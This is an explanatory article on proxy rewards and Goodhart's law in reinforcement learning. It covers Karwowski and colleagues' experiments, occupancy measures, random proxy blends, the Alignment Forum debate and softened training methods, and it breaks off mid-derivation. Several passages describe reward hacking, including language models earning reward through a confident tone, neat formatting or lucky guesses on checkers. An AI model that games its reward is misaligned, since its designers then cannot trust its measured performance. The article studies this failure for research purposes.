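# Proxy rewards and over-optimisation in reinforcement learning experiments

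## What a proxy reward experiment is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, called the reward. Often nobody can write down or measure the score researchers would like to use, so they train the program on a substitute. The substitute is called a proxy reward, and the score it replaces is called the true reward.

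A proxy reward experiment tests how training on a proxy reward affects performance on the true reward. The experimenter fixes a true reward, generates a proxy that resembles it more or less closely, trains an agent on the proxy with increasing optimisation pressure, and measures the agent's performance on the true reward at each level of pressure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran many such experiments in small artificial environments, and most of the notation below is theirs.

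### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a task that unfolds in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state, the learner takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The probability of each possible next state, called a transition probability, depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

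One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it a can or, when the battery is low, return to its base to recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but runs the battery down. The reward is one point per can, with a penalty of three points if the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot.

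A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. In everyday terms it is a habit: "search on a high battery, recharge on a low one" is a policy. The return is the total reward that a run of the process brings in, with later rewards marked down:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, so only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, and rewards in the distant future count almost fully when γ is close to 1. Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so one policy can produce many different runs. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over those runs.

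The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner takes action a first and then follows the policy. In golf, with a penalty of one point per stroke, the value of a ball's position is minus the expected number of strokes left, and the action value is the same count given the player's choice of club for the next stroke. The optimal action value, Q*, assumes the best possible play after that stroke.

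Sutton and Barto don't assign numbers to the robot's quantities. Suppose that a search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1, that half of all searches started with a high battery leave it low, and that γ = 0.9. The value of a high battery under the search-then-recharge policy is then about 13.8. Waiting for one step before resuming the policy has an action value of 1 + 0.9 × 13.8, or about 13.4, so waiting is a small mistake.

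### The occupancy measure

The expected return of a policy mixes up how the policy behaves with how much each piece of behaviour earns. The occupancy measure pulls the two apart. For every state and action it gives the discounted frequency with which the policy takes that action in that state:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The sum runs over all time steps t, and P is the probability that the process is in state s and the learner takes action a at step t. A state-action pair that is certain to occur at the first step adds 1 to its entry, a pair that is certain to occur at the second step adds γ, and so on.

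For the robot's search-then-recharge policy, starting on a high battery, only two entries are nonzero. Searching on a high battery has an occupancy of about 6.9, and recharging on a low battery has an occupancy of about 3.1. They add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that the occupancies have this same sum under every policy. The probabilities at each step sum to 1 over all states and actions, so the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A policy can therefore increase the occupancy of one state-action pair only by reducing the occupancy of others.

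The expected return follows by changing the order of two sums. Start from the average reward at each step, discounted and added up over time, and then collect the terms that belong to the same state and action:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a)

= Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

= Σₛ,ₐ η(s, a) R(s, a)

The last line multiplies each occupancy by the matching reward and adds the results. This is a dot product, so it can be written J = η·R. For the robot, J is 6.9 × 2 + 3.1 × 0 = 13.8, as before.

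The identity matters for proxy experiments because the occupancy measure does not contain the reward, so anyone who has worked out η for a policy can score that policy by any number of reward functions. Suppose the office staff dislike the noise of each search as much as they would dislike losing 1.2 cans. By this second reward a search is worth 0.8, and the search-then-recharge policy earns 6.9 × 0.8, or about 5.5. A robot that always waits on a high battery has its whole occupancy of 10 on waiting and earns 10 by either reward. Searching therefore ranks above waiting by the can count but below it by the staff's reward.

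A policy's occupancy measure determines its behaviour in the states it visits. The probability of an action in a state is the occupancy of that state and action divided by the total occupancy of the state. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this formula for tasks of fixed length. The version in Karwowski and colleagues has an extra factor of 1 − γ, which looks like a mistake, since the probabilities in a state would then sum to 1 − γ instead of 1. The factor does belong in another common convention, which Milosevic and Scherf (2025) use in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*. They multiply the whole occupancy measure by 1 − γ, which turns it into a probability distribution. It then gives the chance of finding the policy in a given state and action at a randomly chosen moment, with early moments more likely to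 be chosen than late ones. Without that factor, J = η·R holds as written.

### Why rewards are proxies

Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for subgoals such as capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game. They advise rewarding the win itself, which works because the rules of chess define a win. No rule defines a helpful answer or considerate driving, so for those tasks the designer has to reward a measurable substitute.

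*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three proxy rewards now used to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its output serves as the reward. This reduces many considerations to a single number, and a confident tone or neat formatting can earn reward by itself if raters tended to approve of it. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human raters with an AI judge, and the reward inherits that judge's blind spots. The third uses an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests or a known answer to a mathematics problem. A checker is precise but narrow, so a lucky guess scores as well as a sound derivation.

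Karwowski and colleagues stress another weakness of learned rewards. A reward model may be accurate on the behaviour in its training data, but as the policy trains, it moves away from that behaviour and towards cases where nobody has checked the reward model.

Some differences between proxy and true reward are harmless. Adding the same constant c to every reward in a task that never ends raises every policy's return by c/(1 − γ), because the total of discounted state visits is the same for every policy. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change. Wang and colleagues accordingly call a reward misspecified only when it fails to preserve the true ordering of outcomes.

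### Goodhart's law, over-optimisation and reward hacking

The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, he wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the law with exams. Marks track knowledge fairly well until students have strong enough reasons to raise their marks by other means, including cheating.

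In reinforcement learning, the law predicts how expected return changes with optimisation pressure, which can be plotted as one curve for the proxy reward and one for the true reward. Both curves start low, when the policy acts at random. They rise together at first because training begins by removing behaviour that earns nothing under either reward. The proxy curve then keeps rising and flattens out near its maximum, while the true curve peaks and falls.

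A single decision is enough to produce this shape. Let there be three actions, A, B and C, with proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 and true rewards of 0.3, 1 and 0. The proxy is right that C is worthless and nearly right about B, but it puts A slightly ahead when A is in truth much worse. With only one decision the occupancy measure is just the list of action probabilities, so each return is a weighted average:

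| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| A and B equally often | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Dropping C increases both the proxy reward and the true reward. Moving from B to A then increases the proxy reward by 0.05 but reduces the true reward by 0.35, which leaves the policy worse than random choice.

Over-optimisation, or Goodharting, occurs when training on the proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. Reward hacking is the wider class of cases in which a policy gains proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward, whether or not the true reward rose at first. If the true rewards of A, B and C were 0, 0.3 and 1, the same three policies would earn true rewards of 0.43, 0.15 and 0, which is reward hacking without over-optimisation because the true reward falls from the start. The difference matters in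 practice because a designer facing over-optimisation can benefit from training on the proxy and stopping in time, but when the true reward falls from the start, it is best not to train on that proxy at all. The literature uses these terms loosely. Wang and colleagues list reward gaming, specification gaming and reward over-optimisation as synonyms or near relatives of reward hacking, so a claim about how common "reward hacking" is depends a good deal on the definition used.

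### The four choices in an experiment

To look for the curve, an experimenter starts with an environment that has states, actions and transitions but no reward, then makes four decisions.

One of the rewards in a proxy reward experiment is the true reward, R0. In small environments, it can be a set of random numbers, one for each state. In a driving simulator, it can be a carefully written formula. In language-model experiments, it is a fixed reward model, called the gold reward model.

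The experimenter also chooses how to generate the proxy, R1. They might blend R0 with a second random reward, leave out some of what R0 counts, or fit a model to a limited number of judgements generated from R0. At least in the simplest designs, this step is finished before the policy's training begins. The choice determines what kind of error the proxy contains and limits what can be learned from the experiment. For example, results from a proxy with random errors may not apply well to one whose errors come from hurried raters.

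The third choice is the training method and how much optimisation pressure it applies. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training pushes the policy towards the proxy's maximum. Karwowski and colleagues measure it on a scale from 0, where the policy picks actions at random, to 1, where it maximises the proxy exactly. Two methods can start at the same random policy and reach the same maximum through different policies, so the true reward may peak partway along one route but not the other. Generating a proxy and training on it are separate steps because a drop in true reward always reflects both, and an experimenter who varies them together cannot tell which caused the drop.

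The last component is a measure of damage. Karwowski and colleagues use the normalised drop height (NDH). They rescale returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then take the fall in true reward from its peak to its value at full pressure. The returns of the three policies in the table are already on that scale, and the drop is 0.35. An experimenter could instead measure the shortfall from the best attainable true reward. That shortfall is 0.70 for the policy that always picks A. The two measures can differ widely. If a policy's true reward rises slowly throughout training and ends at 0.2, the drop is zero and the shortfall is 0.8.

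In a proxy reward experiment, the experimenter must know the true reward but keep it out of training. Outside such an experiment, a designer who has only a proxy can see its score rise but can't tell from that score whether the true reward has begun to fall, and a designer who had the true reward would train on it instead. The experimenter therefore trains only on the proxy, R1, and afterwards scores each trained policy on both R1 and the true reward, R0. In a small environment, scoring a policy takes one occupancy measure, η, and two dot products, η·R1 and η·R0.

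Leaks in the other direction are easy to overlook. If experimenters stop each run when the true reward R0 peaks, or try several training settings and keep the one with the highest R0, they are selecting partly on R0. The damage they report will then tend to be smaller than it would be for a designer without access to R0.

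## How experiments generate proxy rewards

An experimenter studying imperfect rewards needs a supply of them and needs to know how far each one departs from the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues generate two random reward functions, keep one as the true reward, and blend the other into it in increasing amounts. This produces a series of proxies at known distances from the true reward. The method is easy to repeat across many environments, but the resulting proxies are wrong in a different way from most rewards that people write by hand or learn from data.

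### Drawing and blending two random rewards

The environments are small: grids of squares, randomly connected networks of states, and trees. Each has terminal states, where a run ends. The reward depends only on the state the agent moves into, so a reward function is a list of numbers, one per state. Karwowski and colleagues draw these numbers from uniform distributions. U(0, 1), for example, makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. They use three recipes:

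| Recipe | Terminal states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | U(0, 1) | U(−1, 0) |
| Cliff | U(0, 1) at the goal | U(−5, 0) on the cliff, U(−1, 0) elsewhere |
| Path | U(0, 1) | 0 on a random path, U(−1, 0) off it |

The Terminal recipe is for plain grids, networks and trees. The Cliff recipe is for a grid whose bottom row is a cliff, with the goal in the lower-right corner. In the Path recipe, a random walk that moves only right and down joins the upper-left corner of a grid to the lower-right one, and the squares along it carry no penalty. All three recipes tend to penalise wandering and reward finishing, so two rewards from the same recipe share this tendency before any blending.

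From one recipe the experimenters draw two reward functions, R0 and R1. They then set a random fraction σ of the entries to zero, with σ ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, because in many tasks most states don't matter. (When they later varied this sparsity on its own, it had little to do with the size of the drop in true reward: the correlation was about 0.09 in size.) The last step is to interpolate:

R_t = (1 − t) R0 + t R1

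R0 is the true reward and each R_t is a proxy. The proxy equals R0 at t = 0 and the second draw, R1, at t = 1, with no contribution from R0. Each run uses ten proxies from this series.

A grid of four squares is enough to show what blending does. Suppose that the Terminal recipe gives the values in the R0 and R1 columns, and leave out the zeros for now:

| Square | R0 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | R1 |
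|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left (terminal) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Upper right | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.70 |
| Lower left | −0.90 | −0.85 | −0.65 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Lower right (terminal) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

An agent that starts in either of the two middle rows is one move away from both terminal corners, and its best policy is to go straight to the one with the higher reward. Under the true reward, that is the upper-left corner, with a reward of 0.6. The same corner is best under the proxy until t = 0.3, where both corners have a proxy reward of 0.45. Beyond that point, a policy that maximises the proxy goes to the lower-right corner and earns a true reward of only 0.3. This switch is abrupt even though the proxy changes smoothly with t.

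Karwowski and colleagues justify the blending on the grounds that the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that a recipe could have produced any blend of two of its rewards. This holds for the ranges, since a blend of two numbers between −1 and 0 also lies between −1 and 0, but it looks doubtful for the zeros. If the zeros fall on different states in the two draws, blending replaces some of them with nonzero rewards. At σ = 0.9, each draw has a nonzero reward in 10% of states and the blend has one in about 19%. The proxies are then nearly twice as dense as the true reward, so part of the difference between them is not due to t.

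### How far apart the proxies are

The experimenter sets the blending weight t, but Karwowski and colleagues use the projected angle, θ, to measure how much a proxy actually differs from the true reward. They treat each reward function as a vector whose coordinates are its entries. Only the vector's direction matters, because doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

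Before measuring the angle, they remove whatever cannot affect that ranking. For a single decision, this is the average reward across the actions. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the angle between the proxy and true rewards is 31° before subtracting each reward's average and 48° after. In tasks with many steps, this projection also removes potential shaping, as Oliver Hayman, one of the paper's authors, explains in an online comment. Potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a run, these terms cancel except for the one for the starting state, which no policy can change.

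A projected angle of 0° means the two rewards rank all policies identically. At 180° the rankings are reversed, and at 90° a step in the direction that most increases one reward leaves the other unchanged.

The angles in the blended series are easy to work out if R0 and R1 have equal length L and are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. R_t then extends (1 − t)L along R0 and tL at right angles to it, so

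θ = arctan(t / (1 − t))

This gives angles of 6.3° at t = 0.1, 45° at t = 0.5 and 83.7° at t = 0.9. The angle does not increase evenly with t. Going from t = 0 to 0.1 adds 6.3°, while going from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 11.3°.

Two random reward vectors with many entries are usually close to orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between them is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If the entries are independent and average zero, the dot product is a sum of n terms that are as likely to be negative as positive. These terms mostly cancel, so the dot product's typical size grows only as √n, while the product of the lengths grows as n. The size of the cosine is therefore around 1/√n. With 4 entries that is 0.5, so an angle of 60° or 120° would not be unusual. With 100 entries it is 0.1, which puts the angle within about 6° of a right angle. With 512 entries, the number of states in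 the largest random networks, the typical departure from a right angle is 2.5°.

Karwowski and colleagues appeal to this fact to argue that their proxies span a range of distances. But the entries in their recipes don't average zero. For two independent draws from U(−1, 0), the average product is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so the cosine settles near 0.75 however many states there are. That is an angle of 41°. The ratio is the same for U(0, 1) and U(−5, 0). In the four-square grid above, R0 and R1 are 52° apart, and in a three-state example for which Karwowski and colleagues print both reward tables, the two draws are about 36° apart before projection. The starting angle makes a large difference to the whole series:

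| t | θ if R0 and R1 are 90° apart | θ if they are 41° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3° | 3.9° |
| 0.3 | 23.2° | 12.1° |
| 0.5 | 45.0° | 20.7° |
| 0.7 | 66.8° | 29.3° |
| 0.9 | 83.7° | 37.5° |

Projection undoes some of this. In a task that never ends, the shared average is a constant that doesn't affect which policies are better, and removing it brings the angle back towards 90°. But these tasks do end, so an average penalty of 0.5 per step gives the agent a reason to finish early under both rewards. The zeros also widen the angle between the draws. If they fall independently, the cosine before projection drops to 0.75 × (1 − σ), which gives 86° at σ = 0.9. The real angles therefore probably lie between the two columns, at a point that depends on the environment and the sparsity. Two proxies with the same t in different environments may be quite different distances from their true rewards,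 which is a good reason to sort results by angle.

### Other ways to make a proxy

Karwowski and colleagues also summarise earlier work that obtained proxy rewards in other ways. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that leave out some of the features on which the true reward depends. Alexander Pan and colleagues wrote faulty rewards by hand for several environments, and most of them led to reward hacking. Leo Gao and colleagues trained a proxy reward model on the output of a gold reward model, then optimised a language model against the proxy. An experimenter can also infer a reward from a person's behaviour, or let an adversary choose the most damaging reward within some limit.

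The table compares these methods, using the can-collecting robot as the example. Its true reward here takes account of both cans and noise.

| Method | Example | Error it creates | What the results can be generalised to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random blend | Mix the true reward with random numbers | Errors of similar size in every state, unrelated to the task | Other rewards from the same recipe, at the same angle |
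| Omitted features | Count cans and ignore noise | None on what the proxy counts, total blindness to the rest | Incomplete rewards, where more of one feature means less of another |
| Hand-designed error | Pay for every can picked up, even one the robot has just put down | One particular loophole or wrong weight | The same sort of mistake in similar tasks |
| Model fitted to labels | Ask staff to rate clips of the robot and train a model to predict the ratings | Small where labels are plentiful, unknown elsewhere | Learned rewards with similar data, models and raters |
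| Inference from behaviour | Watch a caretaker collect cans and work out what he values | Habits and mistakes that look like preferences | Demonstrators who depart from the assumed model in the same way |
| Adversarial choice | Within a fixed angle, pick the reward that makes the robot's policy look worst | The worst error that the limit allows | Every reward within the limit, as a guarantee |

The last column matters most when somebody quotes a percentage. An experimenter who blends random rewards can say how often over-optimisation occurs, because the method defines a population to count over. The percentage describes only that population, and it might have been different if the experimenter had used only values of t below 0.5 or only very sparse rewards. Hand-designed errors don't support a meaningful percentage, because the experimenter picked each one expecting it to do harm. They are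 better evidence about mechanism, because they show what a capable policy does with a loophole that a real designer might leave open.

Adversarial choice ignores how often each error occurs and looks for the worst one. In the version that Karwowski and colleagues use, the proxy stays fixed and the adversary chooses the true reward from all those within an angle θ of the proxy. This covers the same pairs as fixing the true reward and choosing the proxy, because the angle between two rewards is the same in either direction. Whatever the experimenter proves about the worst case also holds for errors that nobody has thought of, but the result is pessimistic because most errors of a given size are much less harmful than the worst one.

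Two of the methods make it harder to separate generating a proxy from training on it. Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions, and the formula for that assumption may look just like a formula for training a policy. It still belongs to the generation step because it describes the demonstrator, not the policy being trained. With fitted models, the two steps overlap if the experimenter keeps collecting labels on the policy's new behaviour, because the proxy then changes while the policy trains on it. Gao and colleagues also use a gold reward model in place of human raters, which removes the errors raters make when they are tired or swayed by a confident tone. Proxies fitted to the gold model's output therefore cannot show the effects of those errors.

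### Are random rewards a fair test?

Karwowski and colleagues introduced their paper in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Two of the comments challenge the paper's method for generating proxies.

The first objection almost certainly comes from Alexander Turner. The commenter says that he proved "the power-seeking theorems" during his PhD, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) developed the formal theory that phrase refers to. He objects that the geometric argument makes over-optimisation look like the general case only because random high-dimensional rewards are nearly orthogonal, and that choosing reward functions uniformly at random is "an extremely dubious assumption".

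This is only partly right as a criticism of the experiments. Turner notes that he hadn't yet read the paper, and the post leaves out the interpolation step, which produces proxies at small angles to the true reward as well as nearly unrelated ones. A reader who thinks real proxies are within 20° of the true reward can look at only those results. The objection applies more strongly to the overall frequency of over-optimisation, which averages over all the angles in whatever proportions the recipe produces.

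The recipes also draw random rewards for neighbouring squares independently, although the Path recipe is a partial exception. In a real task, neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards, and a designer who misjudges one will probably misjudge the others in the same direction. At t = 0.1 under the Terminal recipe, without zeros, the typical error in a square is about 0.04. Over a route through 100 different squares, independent errors of that size partly cancel and add up to about 0.4, whereas errors in the same direction add up to 4. Training on the proxy will favour routes where the errors raise the proxy reward, so 0.4 is too low for a trained policy. Even so, independent errors are probably a milder test than the consistent errors designers make.

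### Small errors everywhere or a large error somewhere

The other challenge is John Wentworth's, in the same thread under the post by Karwowski and colleagues. In his view Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. He begins with a short proof that a proxy which is nearly right everywhere does little harm. Let U be the true utility of an outcome, and let U′ be a proxy that is never more than ε away from it. Let X* be the best outcome by U and X′ the best by U′. Then

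U(X′) ≥ U′(X′) − ε ≥ U′(X*) − ε ≥ U(X*) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because the two utilities differ by at most ε, and the middle step holds because X′ is the best outcome by U′. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε.

Wentworth argues that real cases of Goodhart's law look nothing like this. In one well-known story, the British offered a reward for dead snakes to reduce the snake population, and people began to farm snakes. Soviet planners rewarded factories for the number of nails they produced, and the factories turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of dead snakes was a reasonable measure of progress while people were hunting wild ones, but it was no longer even roughly right once there were snake farms. Wentworth worries that a theory which starts from a bound on the angle between proxy and true reward assumes that this sort of breakdown doesn't happen.

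The random blends do seem open to this criticism. The Terminal recipe almost never produces a proxy that is correct in 99 states and badly wrong in the hundredth. At t = 0.1, no entry of the proxy can differ from the true reward by more than 0.1. At t = 0.9, the errors are large nearly everywhere.

However, small errors are harmless only if they are small compared with the reward at stake. In the four-square grid at t = 0.3, every entry of the proxy is exactly 0.15 away from the true reward. Just above t = 0.3, the agent goes to the wrong corner and loses 0.3, which is the full 2ε and half of what it could have earned. The loss can be greater in longer tasks, because an error of ε per step can add up to ε/(1 − γ) over a run, which raises the limit on the loss to 2ε/(1 − γ). Turner calls this bound "horrible" in his comment. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step allows a loss of 2. If the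 true reward is a single point for finishing the task, the bound doesn't rule out losing all of it. Approximation errors can therefore cause real damage, particularly where the true reward is sparse, even if Wentworth is right that they didn't cause the famous examples.

Hayman gives the best reply to Wentworth, accepting the examples but locating the problem in what people mean when they call two rewards close. The paper measures closeness by an angle that gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those nobody has visited. Someone who judges the snake bounty by watching honest hunters compares the two rewards only on those hunters' behaviour. The rewards look close on that behaviour but are far apart by the paper's measure, so the bounty does not count as a good approximation under the theory.

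A small example shows the limits of this reply. Suppose a single decision has 100 actions, one of which is to farm snakes. The proxy and the true reward agree exactly on the other 99, of which 50 are worth 1 and 49 are worth −1. Farming snakes has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −2. Someone who checks only the 99 ordinary actions will find an angle of 0° between the two rewards. Over all 100 actions the angle is 23°, so it does reflect the breakdown, as Hayman says. But 23° doesn't sound alarming, even though a policy that maximises this proxy always farms snakes, the worst available action. With 9,999 ordinary actions instead of 99, the angle shrinks to 2.3° and the outcome is just as bad.

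Suppose an experimenter instead blends two random lists of 100 entries, one for the true reward and one for the error, with each entry 1 or −1 at random and t = 0.3. The angle is again about 23°. The proxy rates actions with a 1 in both lists highest, so a policy that maximises it earns the highest possible true reward. Two proxies at the same angle can thus have opposite results under full optimisation, depending on how the experimenter generated the error.

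Another commenter raised the related concern that, under equal weighting, two rewards might look well aligned only because they agree on a vast number of improbable states. Hayman answered that the weighting follows naturally from the mathematics, and that it captures something about generalisation because it requires agreement across most states and actions. That is a fair defence of the angle as a general measure of similarity, but it doesn't help much when only one state matters, as in the snake farm example.

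An experimenter can calculate the angle because both reward functions are known. To bound it, a designer would need to know how wrong the proxy could be in situations that have never come up. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. One participant in the thread wrote of the existing ideas for finding a bound, "I don't rate any of them yet". Hayman concedes that many of the numbers used in the theory are hard to approximate. He thinks the theory is mainly useful for training schemes that can estimate the distance during training, so that the designer collects more information about the true reward before the policy reaches a region where the proxy might fail.

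## How the training method shapes the policy: best response, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy

The training method determines how a proxy reward is turned into a policy. A best response is a policy that maximises the proxy exactly. Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy (MCE) policies are softened versions, which take higher-valued actions more often but give every action some probability. Karwowski and colleagues train with the two softened methods. In both, the regularisation strength α controls how soft the policy is. The optimisation pressure λ = e^(−α) is near 0 when α is large and approaches 1, which corresponds to the best response, as α approaches 0.

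All three methods take a finished reward function as input, so none of them generates a proxy. In the tables of Karwowski and colleagues, "BR" stands for Boltzmann rationality, not best response, so the rows marked BR and MCE compare two softened methods.

### From a reward to a policy

All three methods rely on value iteration, an algorithm that starts with a guess at the value of every state and improves it by repeating two steps:

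Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) ← maxₐ Q(s, a)

The line for Q adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the states the action may lead to. The line for V gives the value of a state if the agent takes the best action available. Karwowski and colleagues use a stopping threshold of 0.001. The calculation yields the optimal action value, Q*, and a best response picks an action with the highest Q* in each state.

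A Boltzmann-rational policy uses the same Q* and softens only the final choice:

π(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q*(s, b)/α)

This formula, the softmax, makes the odds of one action against another equal to exp(gap/α), where the gap is the difference between their values.

The MCE method changes the objective itself. The policy maximises the expected discounted sum of R(s, a) + αH(π(s)), where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how random the choice is. Entropy is 0 when the policy always takes the same action and log n when it takes n actions equally often. In a single state, the problem is to choose probabilities that maximise Σ π(Q − α log π) and add up to 1. At the maximum, Q − α log π is the same for every action, so π must be proportional to exp(Q/α). Substituting this back gives a new second step for value iteration:

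V(s) ← α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives these equations with α set to 1 and calls the procedure soft value iteration. The entropy is called "causal" because the bonus covers only the randomness of the agent's choices, given what the agent knows at the time. A bonus for the entropy of the whole run would also reward randomness in the environment, which would push the agent towards actions with uncertain outcomes.

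The two softened methods differ in how they account for future actions. The Boltzmann formula values each action as if the agent will act optimally from the next step on, even though the policy keeps choosing randomly. The MCE values account for that later randomness and add a bonus for it.

### One decision: the softmax curve

In the three-action example, the proxy rewards of A, B and C are 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and their true rewards are 0.3, 1 and 0. There are no later choices, so Q is just the proxy reward and the two softened methods give the same policy:

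| α | Pressure λ | A | B | C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (uniform) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0 (best response) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

As optimisation pressure increases, large differences in proxy reward affect the policy before small ones. At α = 0.35, the odds of A against C are about 17 to 1, while the odds of A against B are only 1.33 to 1. Up to that point, most of the change in the policy comes from moving probability away from C, which scores badly on both rewards. After that, C has little probability left to lose, so more pressure mainly moves probability from B to A.

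The slope of the true return with respect to 1/α equals the covariance of the proxy and true rewards under the current policy. This covariance is positive while C is common and turns negative soon after α falls below 0.35.

The true return falls by 0.28 from its peak. In the earlier comparison of three policies, the fall was 0.35, measured from a policy that splits evenly between A and B and earns 0.65. The softmax policy never reaches that even split, because by the time it has almost stopped choosing C, it already chooses A more often than B.

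About two-thirds of the fall happens in the last tenth of the pressure scale, which may be why Karwowski and colleagues put 20 of their 27 pressure levels between 0.8 and 0.99. Even at λ = 0.99, where α is about 0.01, the policy is not quite a best response. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, it almost always picks the better one, but if they differ by 0.001, it does so only about 52% of the time.

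The effect of a given pressure also depends on the scale of the reward. The softmax depends only on the ratio of value to α, so multiplying every proxy reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing α by 10. Karwowski and colleagues fix the scale by measuring returns from 0 to 1.

### Two decisions: where the methods differ

Suppose that an agent can go Left or Right. Left ends the episode with a reward of 1.0. Right leads to a second choice between two actions worth 0.9 each, with no discounting. The best response is to go Left. The softened policies go Left with these probabilities:

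| α | Boltzmann-rational | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Boltzmann formula uses the rewards for Left (1.0) and Right (0.9), regardless of how many actions are available after going Right. Under MCE, the second choice adds an entropy bonus of α log 2, so the value of going Right is 0.9 + α log 2. At α = 0.5 that is about 1.25, and the policy goes Right more often than Left even though Right has the lower reward. Left becomes more likely only when α drops below about 0.14.

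Counting routes leads to the same result. Gleave and Toyer show that when the environment has no randomness and there is no discounting, an MCE policy takes each complete route with probability proportional to exp(return/α). One route goes through Left and two go through Right. As α grows, the three routes approach equal probability, so the probability of going Left approaches one third.

An MCE policy at zero pressure need not be uniform in each state. Karwowski and colleagues report that zero pressure gives the uniformly random policy in an example with two states and two actions. This is correct for their example because every state has the same number of actions and the task never ends, so no action leads to more choice later than another.

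The bonus depends on how the programmer lists the actions. If Left led to a screen with two buttons that did nothing, the MCE policy at α = 0.5 would go Left with probability 0.55, the same as under the Boltzmann policy. If instead Right led to ten identical buttons, the probability of going Left would fall to 0.11.

Terminal states can have a similar effect. With five actions and α = 0.1, the entropy bonus is up to 0.16 per step, or 16 over an endless run with γ = 0.99. If the bonus stops when the episode ends, an agent could do better under the MCE objective by wandering forever than by collecting a reward of 1 at the goal. An experimenter can avoid this by continuing to give the bonus after the episode ends.

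The choice of method can also change the measured fall in true return. Suppose the true reward is 0.3 for going Left and 1 for going Right. At zero pressure, the true return is 0.65 for the Boltzmann policy and 0.77 for the MCE policy. Both end at 0.3, so with the same proxy and true reward, the return falls by 0.35 for the Boltzmann policy and 0.47 for the MCE policy. However, Karwowski and colleagues found that the choice between the two methods made little difference across their environments.

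### Does more pressure always raise the proxy return?

Karwowski and colleagues state that the return on the reward being optimised increases with pressure. For MCE policies this follows from a short argument. Let π₁ be the best policy at strength α₁ and π₂ the best at a smaller strength α₂, with expected returns J₁ and J₂ and discounted entropies H₁ and H₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other by its own objective:

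J₁ + α₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + α₁H₂

J₂ + α₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + α₂H₁

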